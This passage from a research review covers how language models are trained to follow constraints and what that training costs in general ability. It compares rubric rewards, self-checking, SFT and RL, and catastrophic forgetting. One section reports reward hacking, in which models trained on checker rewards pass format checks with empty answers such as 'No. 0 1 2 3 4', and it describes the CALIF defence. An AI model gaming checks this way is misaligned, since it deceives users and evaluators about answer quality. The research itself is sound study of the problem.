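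As mentioned earlier, training raised the share of criteria Qwen3 4B met by 15.5 points, to 73.4%. This took only about 900 of these prompts. The trained model still misses about five of the 19 criteria in a typical prompt. Strict success also rose on two benchmarks by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge.

These figures come from a single run with no SFT model for comparison, so they show that rubric rewards work but not that they beat imitation. Rubric training on simulated office tasks also improved a much larger model, the 355-billion-parameter GLM 4.6, from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks of the same kind and from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate customer-service test.

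### Training the model to check its work

A checker used during training can't help a model that doesn't check its own answers after training. *Light-IF* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes many failures to "lazy reasoning", in which a model restates the constraints and writes that it will check them but never does. In the paper's example, the third word of the fourth sentence must be "light" or "lights". The trained model drafts a sentence with "under the neon lights", counts the words, finds that "neon" is third, and rewrites the sentence.

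Researchers first rewarded a model for compliance, and for longer reasoning when the answer did well. They then used supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 responses with good checking habits, some from stronger models, followed by more reinforcement learning. The final reward gives 0.02 to 0.20 for each constraint met and an extra 1 for meeting them all. Qwen3 32B's strict success rate rose from 83.4% to 91.7% on IFEval and from 36.4% to 56.5% on IFBench.

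For Qwen3 1.7B, *Light-IF* also reports results for each training stage. Strict success on IFEval was 69.7% before training, 78.4% after SFT alone, 80.4% after reinforcement learning alone and 84.5% after both. Imitating good reasoning through SFT raised the score nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, and combining the two worked best.

The evidence that laziness causes the failures is weaker. Reasoning length and scores rose together during training, but the reward explicitly favored length in good answers.

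Qin and colleagues describe the same problem as "superficial" reasoning. They skip a training prompt when the model's best response with reasoning scores below its worst response without reasoning, to avoid reinforcing reasoning that makes responses worse.

Imitation worked better than reward when the instruction was about the reasoning itself. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3 32B to follow the six rules from *ReasonIF*, such as reasoning in capitals or without commas. They compared SFT and GRPO with a method that corrects the model's reasoning at the first violation, lets the model continue, and repeats until the reasoning complies. The model then trains only on the corrections, which average less than two tokens each.

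| Qwen3 32B, reasoning that follows the rule (%) | Trained rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13 | 2 |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 64 | 30 |
| SFT on complete GPT-5 responses | 92 | 63 |
| SFT on its own corrected reasoning, every token | 40 | 5 |
| Corrections only, prepared in advance | 87 | 68 |
| Corrections only, updated during training | 97 | 34 |

GRPO probably did poorly because the model rarely complied at first. The model never reasoned in capital letters before training, and GRPO's success rate on that rule averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. A correction gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. Imitating GPT-5 also worked well, but it cut the model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 61% to 43%.

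Yakovleva and colleagues then used corrections to teach the model to draft an answer, review it and revise it. Every training prompt had one output constraint, drawn from three types, so the experiment also tests whether atomic training transfers. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint of those types, compliance rose from 85% to 96%. On prompts with several constraints, it rose from 81% to 85%, which could be chance. On other types of constraint, it fell slightly. The model learned the procedure but not how to notice most violations. It flagged and revised only 18% of its faulty drafts, though 62% of those revisions worked.

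### Passing the check with a worse answer

The main objection to checker rewards is that a model can learn to pass the check without answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt contained only a question, the model wrote an explanation that three language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes IFBench's check but got a 2 from the judges.

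All the leading models tested answered well without the added constraint. With it, quality fell most in the models that complied most often, and models with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. Some loss is unavoidable, since Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can be unnatural, but an explanation can easily include five numbers without getting worse. Artificial Analysis' IFBench ranking would not show this loss of quality, because it counts only whether responses meet the constraints.

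A controlled experiment shows that rewarding checked constraints can lower answer quality. Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints. With the average reward, the mean share of IFBench responses that met every constraint under the loose checker rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with declines in all five configurations. On three rubric benchmarks, the trained models beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

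Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and response *y*,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the checker measures. The second is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone, which the reward leaves out. Simply adding the second factor to the reward doesn't work, because models raise it by repeating predictable phrases.

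Their defence, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, given the request alone, usually set the bottom and top of the range. A new response within the range earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range earns only the checker's reward, and one above it earns nothing.

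| Mean of five configurations | All constraints met on IFBench, loose checker (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward | 44.9 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but kept less than half of the compliance gain. It also beat the untrained models in 40 of the 45 rubric comparisons, so instruction following improved overall despite the lower IFBench score.

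Other defences add a second source of feedback. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences, which takes more compute to run. Qin and colleagues have the model imitate expert answers during reinforcement learning, partly to stop it from writing responses that meet the constraints but are otherwise poor. Rubrics can include criteria about content. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports no systematic loss of quality in an informal reading of sample responses.

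Hong and colleagues report that STAIF maintained or improved scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and conclude that it doesn't sacrifice quality to satisfy the checkers. But MT-Bench mostly tests ordinary requests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro also answered well until a constraint was added. Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured only whether responses passed the checks, so some of their gains on IFBench may come from empty answers too. A fair comparison of reward with imitation would need to train models with each method on the same prompts and rate the quality of the constrained answers. Yoon and colleagues did this only to compare different rewards.

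## What does targeted training cost in general ability?

Rewarding a model only for passing checks can make its constrained answers worse. Targeted training can also damage unrelated abilities, such as programming skill or knowledge of biology. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is often modest and sometimes easy to reverse.

### Why narrow training damages other skills

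A language model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each task. Many of the weights that produce a comma-free answer also help to solve a coding problem, and each training step moves them in whatever direction lowers the loss on the new examples. For a small step of size η, the loss on an old task changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

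Each gradient ∇*L* lists how a task's loss responds to each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the training step helps both tasks, but if the product is negative, the old task gets worse. The training process can't correct for this because it computes its loss only from the new examples, so a model could lose the ability to write Python without any change in the training loss to show it.

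Atomic data may carry a particular risk because it is so narrow. A model trained on thousands of one-letter answers could start giving very short answers to everything. In an extreme case of narrow training, Hewitt and colleagues' chess-trained models answered almost every request with a list of moves.

### Replay, adapters, penalties and the model's own outputs

Replay mixes examples of older tasks into the new training data so that the loss covers them again, and developers have to decide how much to mix in. Huang and colleagues found that a larger share of arithmetic or unit practice made their models better at that skill and worse at word problems. They chose a ratio of 10 to 1 for arithmetic practice and 1 to 1 for unit conversion.

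A small adapter restricts how the model can change. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000. The adapter still acts on every prompt, so it can damage other skills. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) cites earlier work that found LoRA learns less and forgets less than training all the weights.

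A drift penalty adds a cost when the model's output probabilities move away from the original's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The measured difference between the original and trained models is zero when both give every response the same probability. Developers normally measure it on the new training prompts, so they can miss changes on other tasks. Some older methods instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

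Developers can also train a model on its own outputs, through reinforcement learning or through supervised fine-tuning on its responses that pass a check. The correction method in *From Complex to Simple* partly does this, because it edits the model's answer instead of replacing it. The model is already fairly likely to produce these responses, so learning them should require a smaller change to the model.

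### What the instruction-following studies measured

He and colleagues trained LLaMA2 13B on combined constraints, then gave it four general tests. The tests included ARC, which has school science questions; HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage; and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| LLaMA2 13B (%) | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
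|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.04 | 81.94 | 54.64 | 44.12 | 59.94 |
| SFT on corrected answers | 56.74 | 78.39 | 53.01 | 48.17 | 59.08 |
| DPO and SFT on corrections | 57.76 | 79.95 | 53.79 | 48.15 | 59.91 |

He and colleagues conclude that the model kept its general ability. For the version trained with DPO and SFT, the average barely changed, but only because a 4-point gain on TruthfulQA offset losses on the other three tests. The 2-point fall on HellaSwag is unlikely to be due to chance, because that test has about 10,000 questions. The 1.3-point fall on ARC could easily be chance, because ARC has fewer than 1,200.

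Answers to ordinary requests seemed to improve. GPT-4 rated them 8.2 out of 10 on average, up from 7.6, although its grading prompt prioritized precise execution of the instruction.

The table has no row for a model trained on atomic data, so the nearest evidence is a breakdown of IFEval scores by type of constraint. Vicuna 7B's strict success stayed at about 27% after atomic training, but its success at answering in a required language fell from 80% to 25%. LLaMA2's success on constraints such as adding a postscript fell from 81% to 37%. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 20 and 27 constraints, but falls this large are hard to attribute to chance. The atomic constraints may not be the cause, because Vicuna's language score fell just as far after compositional training, and both training sets consisted mostly of general conversations.

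Huang and colleagues tested whether arithmetic practice made models worse at math word problems. LLaMA-2 7B solved 38.67% of the original word problems after ordinary training and 35.78% after arithmetic practice, even though the practice data included word problems to limit forgetting. Mistral 7B scored 55.72% in both cases. The test has only about 1,300 problems, so LLaMA-2's drop could be due to chance.

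They then tested whether LLaMA-2 kept its arithmetic after a second stage of training on word problems alone.

| LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy (%) | After arithmetic practice | After word problems as well |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 97.54 | 98.59 |
| Simple multiplication | 95.75 | 82.27 |
| Long multiplication | 93.45 | 93.82 |
| Simple division | 78.19 | 81.20 |

Most of the new errors in simple multiplication were misplaced decimal points, such as 0.00261 for 2.61 × 0.01. Multiplying by a number with one significant digit was common in the practice data, but it was the one operation that the later word problems mostly left out, so the model got worse at it.

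Neither study shows that atomic training is harmless by itself, because both mixed in other data and neither trained a version without that data for comparison. We also can't tell from Huang and colleagues' results whether their models could still write code or hold a conversation.

### Choosing what to replay

Replay works best when the old examples resemble the data the model was trained on, but most developers don't publish their tuning data. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to rebuild that data from the model itself. They prompted Llama 3 70B with only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that it generated a user's request, and collected 100,000 requests this way. Three models, including Llama, each wrote three answers to every request and scored all nine. Ding and Wang added the best answer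 to the training data.

Ding and Wang then trained Llama 3 70B on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general data, using either their rebuilt data or one of eight public datasets.

| Llama 3 70B (%) | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | Hardest competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.99 | 46.74 | 23.34 |
| Medical and rebuilt data | 81.93 | 46.73 | 23.29 |
| Medical and Evol-Instruct | 82.52 | 45.76 | 22.30 |
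| Medical and Tülu 2 data | 82.69 | 46.47 | 16.62 |
| Medical and GenQA | 80.43 | 43.33 | 15.41 |

Training on the Tülu 2 data gave the highest IFEval score but lowered the model's mathematics score by almost 7 points. A developer who tested only instruction following would have chosen that data without noticing the drop in mathematics.

The type of request seems to matter more than the quality of the answers. When Llama wrote one unfiltered answer to each rebuilt request, it still scored 23.11% in mathematics. Ding and Wang tested only one model. They did not train it on medical data alone, so we can't tell how much forgetting the general data prevented. Their main results also leave out medical questions, so they don't show how much the model learned.

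### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no drift penalty. They trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, so that a poor choice of settings wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six tests of earlier abilities, including IFEval and a coding test, stayed nearly level. The SFT models reached similar scores on the new task, but their scores on the six tests fell much more, especially after training on mathematics.

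Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose a prompt bans commas, and a model answers with short, comma-free sentences 30% of the time, a comma-free list 10% of the time, and prose with commas 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance scales up the first two in proportion, to 75% and 25%. Imitating a teacher that always writes lists raises the list from 10% to 100%. Both models now always obey the ban, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 after reinforcement learning and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 after imitation.

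A curve based on drift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-recognition task, where Shenfeld and colleagues could measure drift more precisely.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it penalises wrong answers, and this apparently isn't the reason. Training on only the model's own correct answers, without penalising the wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but used only examples the model hadn't generated itself forgot about as much as SFT. SFT on responses from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's results. The source of the training responses therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

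Later work mostly supports this account. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, whose own solutions are presumably closer to those of Qwen3 32B. The Qwen model trained this way even beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science test. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes other studies in which SFT caused less forgetting when the training responses were close to the model's own. This account would also fit Yakovleva and colleagues' finding that imitating GPT-5 made Qwen3 32B worse at olympiad mathematics.

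*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning barely lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1's smaller distilled models on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

Training that preserves more of a model's existing abilities can be slower to teach it new ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5 3B's internal circuits than SFT did but took longer to teach it to answer science questions. It also finds that how much a model's outputs drift does not fully predict how much it forgets.

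The strongest counter-evidence comes from a model that reads images as well as text. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 4B on five tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They argue that earlier studies used familiar or narrow tasks, which made forgetting look milder than it is. Across 11 tests outside the training data, the model's average fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after SFT. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than SFT, but it still caused a good deal.

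Adding the usual drift penalty to GRPO slowed learning and did not reliably improve retention. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the penalty measuring drift on the current task, while forgetting depends on drift on earlier tasks. Their method penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and it ended with an average of 64.3%, higher than before training. Training on five unfamiliar tasks in a row is a harsher test than one short stage of constraint training. Neither this experiment nor *RL's Razor* covers models near the size of the strongest ones in late 2026.

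### What instruction tuning costs in code

Instruction tuning can damage skills that a base model already has. In a code editor, a model often has to fill a gap between existing lines, a task that base code models practise during pretraining. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, June 2026), which is unrelated to Rufus-Air, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open code models.

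| Problems solved (%), base → tuned | Filling gaps (SAFIM) | Completing functions (BigCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.95 → 46.35 | 39.74 → 46.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.70 → 57.38 | 54.60 → 59.90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.32 → 23.57 | 38.50 → 41.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.26 → 11.02 | 47.00 → 49.40 |

The tuned models were better at completing a function from a written description but worse at filling gaps in code. The 33B DeepSeek model declined the most, so larger size did not prevent the loss.

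Many of the new failures came from writing too much. In a sample of 50 SAFIM failures from each DeepSeek 6.7B model, the share with extra code rose from 10% for the base version to 58% for the tuned one. A model that adds a whole function where one line belongs may still be able to produce the right line. It has learned to give full answers, which causes failures when the task calls for a fragment.

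Released base and tuned models can differ in many ways, so Chang and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B themselves, on 75,000 and then 110,000 public examples. Its score on BigCodeBench fell from 39.7% to 27.9%, while its score on ClassEval, another code completion test, rose from 35.9% to 59.3%. The average of the two scores rose by almost 6 points despite the 12-point loss on BigCodeBench.

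The SAFIM score also swung between checkpoints. It was 48.0% before tuning, 37.4% after 40% of the second dataset, 50.9% after 80% and 45.3% at the end. The researchers could have reported a serious loss or a small gain, depending on when they stopped. They trained on ordinary coding instructions rather than atomic ones, so the experiment shows that tuning can cause such losses but not how large they would be after atomic training.

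### Skills that break under later training

A model can also pass every test after training and then lose the skill in the next stage of training. In September 2026, Sheikh reported this effect in Qwen3.5 9B, which already solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. One version trained on 579 of the model's own correct solutions, repeating each about eight times. A second trained on 4,480 different solutions once each, with the same number of updates. A third repeated the same 579 problems as the first, but with a new correct solution each time. All three then received ordinary instruction tuning that did not teach mathematics.

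| Qwen3.5 9B, competition problems solved (%) | After reasoning training | After one pass of instruction tuning | After 20 harsher updates instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, about eight times | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| Different solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

The third version shows that repeating the same text caused the harm, rather than having few problems. The researcher made every model reason before answering, so the drop wasn't simply due to models skipping their reasoning. After the harsher updates, 160 examples of reasoning on new problems closed 98% of the gap, so the later training had suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

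Replaying the original solutions during the later stage also helped. In a gentler test, the first version lost 13.1 points more than the second without replay, but only 1.1 points more when the original solutions made up 6.25% of each batch.

Drift may not fully explain Sheikh's results. Another version, trained without repeated text, had drifted about three quarters as far from the original model as the drilled one, but later training did not harm it.

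When the skill was new, repetition instead made the model learn it less well. On multiplication in base 7, which the model could hardly do within its token limit, the version trained on repeated solutions scored 37.9%, compared with 66.3% for the version trained on each solution once.

Sheikh did not train models on constraints, but atomic datasets are often small, and repeating a few hundred examples many times is an easy way to get more training from them. Writing several valid answers to each instruction would be a sensible precaution. A developer who adds atomic training to someone else's reasoning model should also retest its reasoning, because that model may have learned from repeated solutions.

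### What "no harm" would have to mean

A study that claims atomic training does no harm should test at least knowledge, reasoning, code, open-ended answers and safety behaviour. Some of the open-ended requests should include constraints, because the loss of quality caused by checker rewards may not appear without them. Safety matters because training a model to follow every instruction could make it less likely to refuse a dangerous one. Neither He and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this.

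The study should also judge each test separately. Here is an imagined model before and after training:

| Score (%) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Open-ended answers | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 | 65 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 72 |
| After | 72 | 68 | 45 | 80 | 95 | 72 |

A model's average test score can stay the same even when it solves a quarter fewer coding problems. Luo and colleagues' method raised the average across 11 tests by almost 5 points, but accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68% to 49%.

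Researchers should decide before training how large a loss they would accept on each test. If that margin is δ, the observed loss is *d* and its standard error is SE, the result supports "no harm" only if

$$d + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

Suppose the largest acceptable loss is 2 points and the test has 1,000 questions. After training, the model gets 43 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 38 right that it used to get wrong. The measured loss is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.9, so the true loss could plausibly be as high as 2.3 points. The measured loss is not statistically significant, but a true loss of more than 2 points can't be ruled out. With four times as many questions and the same rates of change, the upper limit would be 1.4 points, and the model would pass.

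This calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, but results also vary between training runs. When Sheikh repeated the main experiment with new problems and random seeds, the extra loss after the harsher updates ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, so an estimate of the damage from a single run might be far off.

Sheikh's study is a good template for such a test. It set thresholds in advance, including a 3-point margin for treating two models as equally robust, and reported all 70 of its predictions, including the 17 that failed. For atomic training, the comparison should include a version trained without replay of general data and one trained only on the same amount of general data. Without both, it would be hard to tell whether the general data was hiding harm from the atomic examples or causing harm itself.
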